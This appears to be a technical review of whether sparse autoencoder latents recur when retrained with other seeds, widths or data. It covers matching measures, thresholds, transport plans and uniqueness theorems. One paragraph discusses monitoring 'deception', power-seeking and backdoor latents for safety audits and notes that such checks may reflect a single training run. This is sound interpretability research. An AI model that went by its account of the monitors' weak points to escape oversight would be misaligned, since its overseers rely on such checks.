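# Are interpretable features stable units? Evidence from sparse autoencoders retrained with other seeds, sizes and data

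## Background: features, sparse autoencoders and what a stable unit would be

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and each of its layers represents the current token as a long vector of numbers called an activation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer neural networks, and they look for the parts that make up these activations. One of their standard tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, called its dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary, together with the rule for when it is active, is called a latent.

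Many latents seem to match concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or Arabic script. But retraining the SAE with a different random seed, dictionary size or training text yields a different dictionary. So it is unclear which latents correspond to features, meaning properties that the model represents, and which are by-products of the SAE's training.

### Why neurons proved poor units

Researchers first hoped that the single neuron, one coordinate of a layer's output, would be the unit for interpreting a network. That hope faded because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another neuron, in the small language model the paper studies,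 responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. When such a neuron is active, we can infer little about what the network has registered.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network may represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, which works as long as few features are present at once. But a neuron can respond to several features even when the network has no more features than neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features that lie along the axes of two neurons. Rotating both features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, but their directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost.

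Bricken and colleagues add a case with a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even without crowding.

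Some researchers still consider neurons a viable unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that recent work tracing computations through SAE-like latents has not compared them with neurons, so nobody knows how much of an improvement the latents are. It also acknowledges that a reasonably comprehensive neuron-level account still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

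### The linear representation hypothesis

If neurons are the wrong axes, features may lie along other directions. That guess is the linear representation hypothesis. In the form Shi and colleagues use, a text $t$ has properties such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", with values $\rho_j(t)$, and the activation is approximately their weighted sum:

$$x(t) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(t)\, w_j$$

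Here $w_j$ is a fixed direction for property $j$. SAE research also needs to assume sparsity, which means that only a few of the values are nonzero on any one input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) includes sparsity in the definition, with $M$ nonnegative features and at most $K$ of them nonzero at a time. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes finding the features as an inverse problem. The researcher sees only the activations and must recover both the directions and the values.

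Sparsity makes it possible to recover features when they outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues place three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first feature is present, with a positive value $t$, then projecting the input onto the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Setting the negative numbers to zero recovers the feature values exactly. If all three features are present equally, their directions cancel, and no method can distinguish the result from an input with no features.

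Researchers disagree about how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. They consider the strong version refuted because, for instance, language models represent days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute. Whether a representation appears linear can also depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on the board game Othello, simple linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but the same kind of classifier reached 99% when trained to distinguish "my" stones from "your" stones.

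Most SAE papers assume the hypothesis without testing it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined it by making controlled changes to the meaning of natural text and recording which latents were active. The changes in active latents did not match the conceptual changes people perceive, which suggests that meanings do not simply add up latent by latent. If the hypothesis fails for some concept, an SAE will still return latents for it, but they will have to approximate a shape that no single direction fits.

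### How an SAE works

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two halves of an SAE, encoder and decoder, as

$$f = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list $f$ with one number per latent, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of those numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by that latent's decoder direction, a column of $W^{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

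$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction and $S$ penalises having many or large active latents. Only some designs use the last term, for example to revive latents that have stopped firing. Bricken and colleagues kept the encoder this simple on purpose. A stronger solver might dig out features that the model itself has no means of reading.

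For example, a small sparse autoencoder might take activations with two coordinates and have three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions with a bias of −0.05 for each latent, and the decoder bias is zero. For the activation (2, 0.3), the encoder first computes 1.95, 0.25 and −1.49. The ReLU function then replaces negative numbers with zero, giving latent values of 1.95, 0.25 and 0. The decoder returns 1.95 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 1) = (1.95, 0.25), with a squared error of 0.005.

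The original SAEs combined ReLU with an L1 penalty, in which $S$ is the sum of the latents' values. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty in this example is 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22 and the total loss is 0.225. A perfect reconstruction would need values of 2 and 0.3, which would raise the loss to 0.23, so the SAE achieves a lower loss by undershooting. This bias is called shrinkage. An SAE could also reduce the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the latents' values smaller and the decoder directions longer. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1.

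TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ highest scores on each input. With $k$ = 1, the toy SAE keeps 1.95 and discards 0.25. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and passes a score through unchanged if it clears the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 has the same effect as TopK on this activation. On (2, 1), the second latent scores 0.95, which JumpReLU keeps and TopK still discards. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid shrinkage by directly penalising the number of active latents (L0). Leask and colleagues note that, with this method, the designer cannot set the sparsity level directly and has to find the right penalty by resource-intensive trial and error.

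None of these recipes refers to the model's concepts. Suppose the mixture (2, 0.3) is common in the data. A latent pointing exactly along it could rebuild the activation alone, for a loss of about 0.20 instead of 0.225, so training would tend to favour learning that latent. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small dictionary might have six latents for three colours and three shapes, while a larger one has nine latents for combinations such as "blue square", because using one active latent is sparser than using two. This effect, called composition, can occur even if the model stores colour and shape separately.

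### How splitting came to light

The first large set of dictionaries gave the first sign that features might not be stable units. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The narrowest SAE had a single latent for base64, a scheme that encodes data as strings of letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers noticed that the strings it responded to decode into ordinary ASCII text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents. The researchers called this feature splitting.

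The three latents differed in meaningful ways. The digit latent, for example, gave much less weight to digits as the next token, which makes sense because two adjacent digits would normally have formed one token. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of them. On that view, the choice of width hardly matters. Their data complicated this view, because latents could "both split and merge" from one dictionary to the next instead of branching neatly.

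Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. They found splitting again, with one "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary corresponding to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. But the larger dictionaries also contained a group of latents about earthquakes that had no related latent in the smallest, so these could not have come from splitting.

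How often a concept appeared in the training text explained much of whether it had a latent. Frequently mentioned chemical elements nearly always had one, and rarely mentioned elements did not. A concept was more likely than not to have a latent once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Even the largest dictionary, where about 65% of the latents had died during training, had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. A missing latent is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the feature. The model may also represent a rare concept by combining several broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

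### What would count as a canonical unit

Researchers hoped that SAEs would find a canonical set of units, which Leask and colleagues define as one that is unique, complete and atomic. A unique set has no alternative versions, a complete set leaves out no feature, and an atomic set has no units that divide into smaller ones. The base64 latent casts doubt on atomicity, and the earthquake latents show that the smallest dictionary was incomplete. Leask and colleagues moved latents between dictionaries and trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. They concluded from these experiments that no single width yields a canonical set.

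That verdict is about whole dictionaries. A dictionary can fail all three tests and still contain many latents that turn up in every run, and for most uses it is the individual latent that counts. To judge one, a researcher can change three things. A new seed alters only the SAE's random starting weights, so any disagreement comes from the training process itself. A new width alters how finely the dictionary can divide things, much as biologists can sort the same cells into few or many types. New training text alters which concepts are frequent enough to earn a latent. After any of these changes, a given latent may meet one of several fates:

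- It recurs: the new dictionary has a latent with nearly the same direction, active on nearly the same inputs.
- It splits into several narrower latents, as "San Francisco" did.
- It merges with another, as "blue" and "square" do in "blue square", or as correlated features do when a dictionary is too small to separate them.
- It vanishes, with no counterpart in the new dictionary.
- A latent appears that had no counterpart in the old one, like those for earthquakes.

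Some cases fall between these. Shi and colleagues describe a latent in Google's Gemma 2 2B that activates on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word activates instead. This is called absorption. The general latent's best examples do not show the gap.

Disappearing under a new seed counts more heavily against a latent than splitting in a larger dictionary, which may just be refinement. A latent that recurs may still be an artefact, because every run is trained to use few active latents and this may produce the same artefact each time. Shi and colleagues therefore require separate evidence for the claim that a direction can be recovered and the claim that the model's behaviour depends on it.

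Stability matters for safety because people want to base claims on particular latents. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and backdoors in code, but warned that knowing about lies is different from telling them. Suppose a company monitors a "deception" latent and reports that it did not activate during a test. If a retrained dictionary has no such latent, or has one that another latent suppresses in exactly the relevant cases, the result reflects one training run rather than the model. Stability may matter even more when SAEs are used for discovery. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) grant that simpler methods often beat SAEs at detecting or steering a concept chosen in advance, but argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, including in audits of AI systems. An auditor who uses an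 SAE this way has no prior definition of the concept to check the latent against, so a safety claim based on that latent should at least survive retraining the dictionary.

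## How two learned latents are judged to be the same

Deciding whether a latent recurs in another dictionary requires a measure of similarity and a rule for pairing latents. The share that recur can depend heavily on both, so a stability figure means little without them. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs that differed only in their seed on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model for children's stories. About 1% of the latents recur if a counterpart must have a similar decoder direction, and about 30% do if it must instead be active on similar inputs, with the same numerical threshold. These dictionaries had only 64 latents and little training, so neither rate is typical.

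### Direction, co-activation and effect

The most common measure is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions $d_j$ and $d_k$:

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = \frac{d_j \cdot d_k}{\|d_j\|\,\|d_k\|}$$

Decoder cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that it needs only the SAEs' weights but does not test whether the latents are active on the same tokens. Some studies ignore the sign, so opposite directions count as a match. That is questionable for most SAEs, whose latents can add their direction but never subtract it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* keeps the sign for SAEs and ignores it only for principal component analysis (PCA), where signs are arbitrary.

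Co-activation compares the latents' values $f_j$ and $f_k$ on the same inputs, with $\mathbb{E}$ standing for the average over those inputs:

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

Co-activation is 1 if the two latents' values are always proportional and 0 if the latents are never active together. Unrelated latents can score high by chance if both are often active. For example, two unrelated latents that each take a constant value on a random half of the inputs have a co-activation of 0.5. Subtracting each latent's average first gives the ordinary Pearson correlation, which is less prone to these chance scores. In the TinyStories dictionaries, the average score of paired latents was 0.57 by co-activation and 0.48 by Pearson correlation.

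A third measure compares what the latents do to the model's output. If $G$ is the part of the model after the SAE's layer, removing latent $j$ from an activation $x$ changes the output by

$$e_j(x) = G\big(x - f_j(x)\,d_j\big) - G(x)$$

The similarity of effect is the same kind of normalised average, with $e_j \cdot e_k$ in place of $f_j f_k$. It takes a lot of computation, because the researcher has to rerun the rest of the model for every latent. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if $G$ were linear, this similarity would equal the co-activation multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after $G$ has transformed them. Latents that are never active together would then have a similarity of effect of zero, even if their decoder directions were identical. Real models are not linear, so the formula holds only approximately, and only for small changes.

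### How the measures can disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues proved that decoder similarity and co-activation can disagree completely, even if the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. Suppose every activation is a multiple $z$ of one direction $g$, and latents J and K both have $g$ as their decoder direction. J takes the value $z$ when $z$ is at most 2, and K takes the value $z$ when $z$ is larger. Their decoder similarity is 1 because they share a direction, but their co-activation is 0 because they are never active together. The two latents might stand for mild and strong versions of one property.

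For the opposite case, suppose every activation is a multiple $z$ of $g_1 + g_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. J and K both take the value $z$, but J's decoder direction is $g_1$ and K's is $g_2$. The decoder similarity is then 0 and the co-activation is 1, because the SAE has split one property into two latents that always activate together.

In the proof, a latent's activation can follow any nonnegative rule. A plain ReLU encoder could not produce the first case exactly, because J would have to switch off as its input grew. But latents that come from splitting can closely resemble J and K, with nearly the same direction and no inputs that activate both.

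Latents with similar directions can also have opposite effects. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if only the second coordinate affects the output, removing the two latents changes the output in opposite directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high decoder cosine and how many pass a test on the output.

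In trained dictionaries the disagreement is usually milder. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that paired latents with similar directions tended to be active about equally often in both runs, though this does not show that they were active on the same inputs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a language-model latent whose counterparts in two other seeds had cosines of 0.65 and 0.79. The strongest examples for all three latents showed the same pattern. A threshold of 0.7 would count the latent as recurring in one of the other runs but missing from the other.

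### From similarities to pairs

Suppose dictionary A has latents A1 and A2, dictionary B has B1 and B2, and their similarities are:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

With nearest matching, each latent in A takes the most similar latent in B. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) writes this as

$$\text{match}(j) = \arg\max_k \; d_j \cdot d_k$$

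for directions of length 1. A1 and A2 both take B1, so the average similarity is 0.875 and both latents count as matched, although B2 is left over.

In one-to-one matching, two latents cannot share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65, because pairing A1 with B1 would leave A2 with a similarity of 0.10. The average is 0.825 and both latents still count as matched, but A1 is not paired with B1, its most similar latent.

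Exclusive matching rejects ambiguous pairs. One version accepts two latents only if each is the other's nearest, which leaves the pair A1 and B1. A stricter version also requires that neither latent has another candidate above the threshold, and no pair in the table passes at a threshold of 0.7. The match rate for the same four numbers is therefore 100%, 50% or 0%, depending on the matching rule.

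Nearest and one-to-one matching give similar averages for real dictionaries of equal width. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared them on SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and found that nearest matching gave an only slightly higher average. The difference came from latents whose nearest counterpart was already paired with another latent. In the TinyStories dictionaries, the average was 0.435 with nearest matching and 0.408 with one-to-one matching. The choice matters more when the widths differ, because one-to-one matching must leave the surplus latents unpaired, even if they are legitimate pieces of a latent that split.

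Researchers can also require the encoder weights to match, since these largely determine when a latent is active. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as shared only if one-to-one matching gives it the same partner on the encoder as on the decoder, with both similarities above 0.7. This takes some account of when latents are active without running any text through the model.

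### Transport plans

All these rules give a latent either one partner or none, which suits neither splitting nor absorption. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. It lets a latent divide itself among several partners. The comparison has four steps:

1. Give each latent a weight equal to its energy, $\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]$, with decoder directions scaled to length 1. Divide by the dictionary's total, so that the weights $a_j$ in the first dictionary and $b_k$ in the second each sum to 1.
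2. Set a cost for moving weight between each pair of latents. With co-activation as the measure, the cost is $c_{jk} = 2(1-\rho(j,k))$, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for latents that are never active together.
3. Find the table $P$ of amounts to move that minimises

$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk} + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, a \otimes b)$$

 while sending out exactly $a_j$ from each latent in the first dictionary and delivering exactly $b_k$ to each latent in the second. The KL term is smallest when every latent spreads its weight over all possible partners in proportion to their energy. A larger $\varepsilon$ therefore blurs the plan, but also makes it easier to compute.
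4. Read off the results. The total cost $\sum c_{jk}P_{jk}$ measures how far apart the dictionaries are, and $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the fraction of latent $j$ that goes to latent $k$.

Suppose a latent splits into two narrower latents that share its direction, are never active together, and carry 64% and 36% of its energy. The transport plan sends 64% of the original to the first and 36% to the second. Their co-activations with the original are the square roots of those shares, 0.8 and 0.6, so a co-activation test with a threshold of 0.7 would accept the first and reject the second, though both are exact pieces of the original. The same test would accept both pieces of an even two-way split, at 0.71, and reject all the pieces of an even three-way split, at 0.58. The transport plan matches the original to all its pieces in each case, but the total transport cost in the 64/36 example is 0.54, so a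 perfect split does not count as perfect agreement.

Absorption is harder to spot. Suppose the word "short" supplies 10% of the energy of the latent for words beginning with S, and in a second dictionary the latent for "short" absorbs that share and covers both properties. In the idealised model of Suvorikova and colleagues, the plan sends 90% of the original S latent to its counterpart and 10% to the latent for "short", so it measures how much was absorbed.

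A user relying on decoder cosine here might trust the general latent, which now misses some of its cases, and discard the latent for "short", which is active on exactly the same inputs as before. The general latent's direction hasn't changed, so its cosine is 1. The direction of the latent for "short" has tilted towards the general one. The cosine between its old and new directions is 0.71 if the two properties are equally strong on that word, and 0.45 if the general property is twice as strong.

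The direction of comparison matters. In the TinyStories dictionaries, latent 21 from one seed and latent 13 from another both respond most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about family, the plan sends 98.75% of latent 21 to latent 13, but that amount makes up only 54.76% of latent 13, which has about 1.8 times the energy weight. The rest of latent 13 comes from other latents. Latent 13 also seems broader, since family words account for 54% of its energy, against 81% for latent 21. Under a one-to-one rule, these could count as the same latent, whereas the plan suggests that latent 21 is nearly contained in latent 13.

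The method gives clean results for splitting and absorption when the latents involved are considered in isolation, but in a full dictionary all latents compete for partners. Basing the costs on effects on the output instead of co-activation can also produce a quite different plan for the same absorption. The blurring can be severe too. Comparing an SAE with itself should match every latent to itself, and at $\varepsilon$ = 0.10 this nearly happened in the TinyStories-1M dictionaries. In the Pythia-160M dictionaries, only 28 to 29% of the weight stayed on the same latent at that setting, so fractions for individual latents there are hard to trust.

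Weighting by energy also gives a few latents great influence. In one model, two or three latents held half the energy. In the larger models, high-energy latents were active in most documents, often on punctuation and function words. Someone who wants to know how many concepts recur may prefer to weight every latent equally.

Measures based on activity also depend on the text used for the comparison. For the same TinyStories-1M dictionaries, the average cost was 2.6% higher on stories about family than on stories about animals. The difference did not clearly appear in the three larger models that Suvorikova and colleagues tested with ten seeds.

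Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, apply transport within each pair of latents instead. They represent a latent by the model activations on which it is strongest, weighted by how strong it is on each. The distance between two latents depends on how much weight must move, and how far, to turn one weighted collection into the other. They then match each latent to its nearest counterpart. Two latents can be close without being active on any of the same tokens, as long as the model represents those tokens similarly, which helps when a comparison uses few examples. The method could also place the pieces of a split latent close together, which a researcher may or may not want.

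Cao and colleagues designed their method mainly to compare different layers, where decoder directions may not be comparable. They asked a language model whether the captions of matched latents described similar things. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, it judged 58.6% of their matches similar, compared with 20.4% of those made by decoder cosine. Between two adjacent layers of GPT-2, the figures were close, at 68.2% and 66.2%. The captions were based on the tokens that activated the latents, so this test favours a method that uses the same information. When the researchers replaced latents with their matches, the prediction error of the model under study was almost the same for both methods. But within a single layer of Gemma, volunteers also preferred the new method's matches for latents that respond to particular sums, such as those whose first number is 5.

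### One score for two dictionaries

Song and colleagues propose a simpler summary, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of $n$ latents each,

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(j,k)\in M}\frac{|d_j\cdot d_k|}{\|d_j\|\,\|d_k\|}$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. This is the average absolute decoder cosine under Hungarian matching. With more than two runs, they average over all pairs of runs. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical apart from the order, length and sign of their directions.

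PW-MCC, which measures agreement between runs, was tested on synthetic data generated from known features. With 16 features and 16 latents, TopK SAEs reached an average cosine of 0.97 with the true features, while ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty reached 0.63. PW-MCC tracked agreement with the true features in both cases, but not when the dictionary was too large. With 80 true features and 160 latents, agreement with the true features was 0.95 but PW-MCC was only 0.77, because each run had several good candidates for the same feature and different runs kept different ones. PW-MCC can therefore be low even when the SAEs have found the right features.

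They then trained seven kinds of SAE on two language models, with 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M and 65,536 for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK SAEs limit the average number of active latents over a batch, and Gated SAEs determine whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and P-Anneal SAEs change the form of the sparsity penalty during training.

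| Type of SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These values are closer to best cases than to typical ones, because Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each type and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. The JumpReLU figures show that a ranking from one model may not hold in another.

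The average of 0.82 covers a wide range. In the TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, pairs of the rarest latents had an average cosine of 0.51, while pairs of the most frequent latents averaged 0.96. Song and colleagues warn that researchers who rely on consistency could overlook rare features that matter, such as those for minority groups or less common languages.

They also had a language model write an explanation of each latent and rate the similarity of paired latents' explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for pairs with cosines around 0.1, 4.1 for cosines between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.3 for cosines above 0.58. Direction is therefore informative about meaning, but some pairs with low cosines also seem to match. For example, two latents with a cosine below 0.58 both had explanations about the word "yellow", and the model rated the similarity of these explanations 9.

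Song and colleagues want papers on SAE methods to report PW-MCC routinely, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. Reconstruction always improves as the number of active latents in a TopK SAE, $k$, increases, so researchers cannot use it to tell when $k$ is too high. In their synthetic data with 8 features active at a time, recovery of the true features was best at $k$ = 8. PW-MCC tends to follow recovery, so it could help researchers choose $k$ when they do not know the true features. Song and colleagues also argue that people who share a dictionary, or use its latents to steer a model, already assume that the latents are more than accidents of one run.

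Most of the computation in this check goes into training the SAE at least twice. Comparing the Gemma dictionaries took only a few hours on an ordinary processor. Song and colleagues accept that longer training may be a better use of compute in a one-off study, but they think the study should then list the missing check as a limitation.

Some researchers object that SAE latents are just a useful way to break up activations, so there is no reason to expect one correct list. Song and colleagues reply that even a merely useful decomposition is more valuable if others can reproduce it. That seems right, but it is a better argument for reporting some measure of consistency than for reporting PW-MCC in particular. PW-MCC ignores the latents' activity and effects, counts opposite directions as matches, and penalises splitting. The full distribution of cosines and a measure of co-activation would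 be more informative and need no extra training runs.

### The 0.7 threshold and chance matches

To count recurring latents, researchers have to set a threshold for similarity. Many use a cosine similarity of 0.7 between decoder vectors. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses this threshold, taken from Leask and colleagues, to estimate how likely a latent is to reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with a new seed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also uses it by default.

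The threshold is permissive. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, at which one direction accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and another dictionary has a "blue square" latent halfway between them. Its cosine with each is 0.71, so nearest matching would count both "blue" and "square" as having recurred, even though neither has its own latent in the other dictionary. A threshold of 0.8 would prevent this, but it would also reject more latents like the one with cosines of 0.65 and 0.79, whose meaning seemed to carry over. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, reports the share of matches at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so readers can see how much the result depends on the threshold.

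A cosine also has to be judged against what chance would produce. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, a random direction's best match among 16,384 others has a cosine of only about 0.14. With fewer dimensions, chance matches are much closer. The TinyStories-1M dictionaries have 64 latents in 64 dimensions, where random directions would have an average best match of just under 0.3, so the observed 0.435 is only modestly above chance. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, 80 latents in 20 dimensions had an average cosine of 0.74 with their partners among 800 true features, compared with about 0.68 for random directions.

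A researcher can estimate the chance level by randomly rotating one of the dictionaries and matching again. The rotation keeps all the angles within that dictionary but destroys its relation to the model. This test is easy to pass. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and two SAEs may match better than they would after a rotation just because both concentrate on the high-variance directions. If all the latents lay in the same 20 dimensions, even random ones would usually have a best match above 0.7 in a dictionary of 16,384.

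PCA is a tougher comparison. It finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, without looking for sparse features, and it always gives the same result on the same data. If principal components match as well as latents do across two samples of text, the agreement between the SAEs may only reflect the overall shape of the data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* applies the same matching rules to PCA and its SAEs.

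Shared starting weights can also create matches. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) compared an SAE's random starting dictionary with its final one and found an average cosine similarity of 0.895 after Hungarian matching. At a threshold of 0.7, much of the untrained dictionary would count as a match for the trained one. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a stricter threshold of 0.9 and trained its SAEs on about 200 million activations. Two runs with the same starting weights but a different data order shared 30% of their latents, while runs with different starting weights shared 20%. The share of latents matched across seeds rose during training, so match rates from SAEs with different training budgets are not directly comparable.

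Two latents that are active on most inputs will overlap whatever they represent, so co-activation needs its own check. Shuffling the inputs for one dictionary before computing the scores preserves how often and how strongly each latent is active. It also breaks any real link between latents in the two dictionaries, so any similarity that remains is due to chance.

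## Mathematical results: when a dictionary is unique and why training splits or merges features

Whether two dictionaries ought to agree depends on whether the activations have a single best description as sparse sums and whether SAE training leads to it. No measure of similarity can answer this question. Researchers have proved that a single description exists under strict assumptions, and have shown that for several common relations between features, mixing the features gives an SAE a lower loss than separating them.

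### When only one dictionary fits

In signal processing, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) and Hillar and Sommer (2015) proved conditions under which sparse data determine a dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* summarises these results. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ directions from a list of $M$, and the data contain enough different combinations of them. Then any dictionary that reproduces every activation with $M$ latents, at most $K$ of them active at once, has the same directions, possibly in a different order.

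The case $K$ = 2 shows why. Activations built from directions $a_1$ and $a_2$ fill part of a plane, and those built from $a_1$ and $a_3$ fill part of another. A second dictionary that uses two latents at a time must have a pair of latents in each plane. If the two pairs had no latent in common, they would span four dimensions, but the two planes together span only three. So the pairs share a latent, which must lie along $a_1$, where the planes meet. The same argument works for every other direction.

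Someone training an SAE knows neither $M$ nor $K$, so a result that fixes both is of limited use. *A Testable Theory* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg), which calls the true directions atoms, lets the competing dictionary differ in size and sparsity level. Any dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly must have a sparsity level of at least $K$, however many latents it has. If it has fewer than $M$ latents, it must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs.

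In their illustration, someone with a very small vocabulary sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person needs a second word that cancels the sidewalk. The vocabulary is no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and describing a lone tree takes two words instead of one.

For almost every choice of directions, the required number of active latents much more than doubles. In $d$ dimensions, a dictionary with $M'$ latents instead of $M$ needs at least $1 + (d-1)(M-M')/M$ active latents. In the 3,072 dimensions of the Gemini text embeddings that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg study, a dictionary 10% too small would need at least 309.

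The proof of the doubling result connects each atom to the latents that rebuild it. Any $2K$ atoms need at least $2K$ latents between them, because the atoms are linearly independent. Any $K$ atoms can occur together, so the latents that rebuild them cannot outnumber the dictionary's sparsity level. A new combinatorial lemma shows that, if this level is below $2K$, every atom can have a latent of its own, so the dictionary has at least $M$ latents. A smaller dictionary therefore needs a sparsity level of at least $2K$. Computer-checked proofs in the language Lean accompany the theorems.

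The theorem requires the sums to be exact, with no negative values, and no combination of up to $2K$ atoms may come close to cancelling out. Every set of $K$ atoms must also occur together somewhere in the data, in strengths varied enough to fill all $K$ dimensions. With 100,000 atoms and 50 active at a time, there are more than $10^{185}$ such sets, and many would combine properties that exclude each other. No body of text fully meets this condition, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

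### What an undersized dictionary recovers

Real dictionaries probably have far fewer latents than the model has features, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's second main theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the prevalence of atom $i$, the share of inputs on which it is active, and let $T(m)$ be the combined prevalence of all atoms below rank $m$. A dictionary with $m$ latents recovers every atom for which

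$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom, and that its value predicts well when the atom is active.

The dictionary must have the correct sparsity level $K$ and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. In the data, exactly $K$ atoms must be active on every input, each atom must sometimes occur without any given other atom, and the strengths of the active atoms must vary over their whole range.

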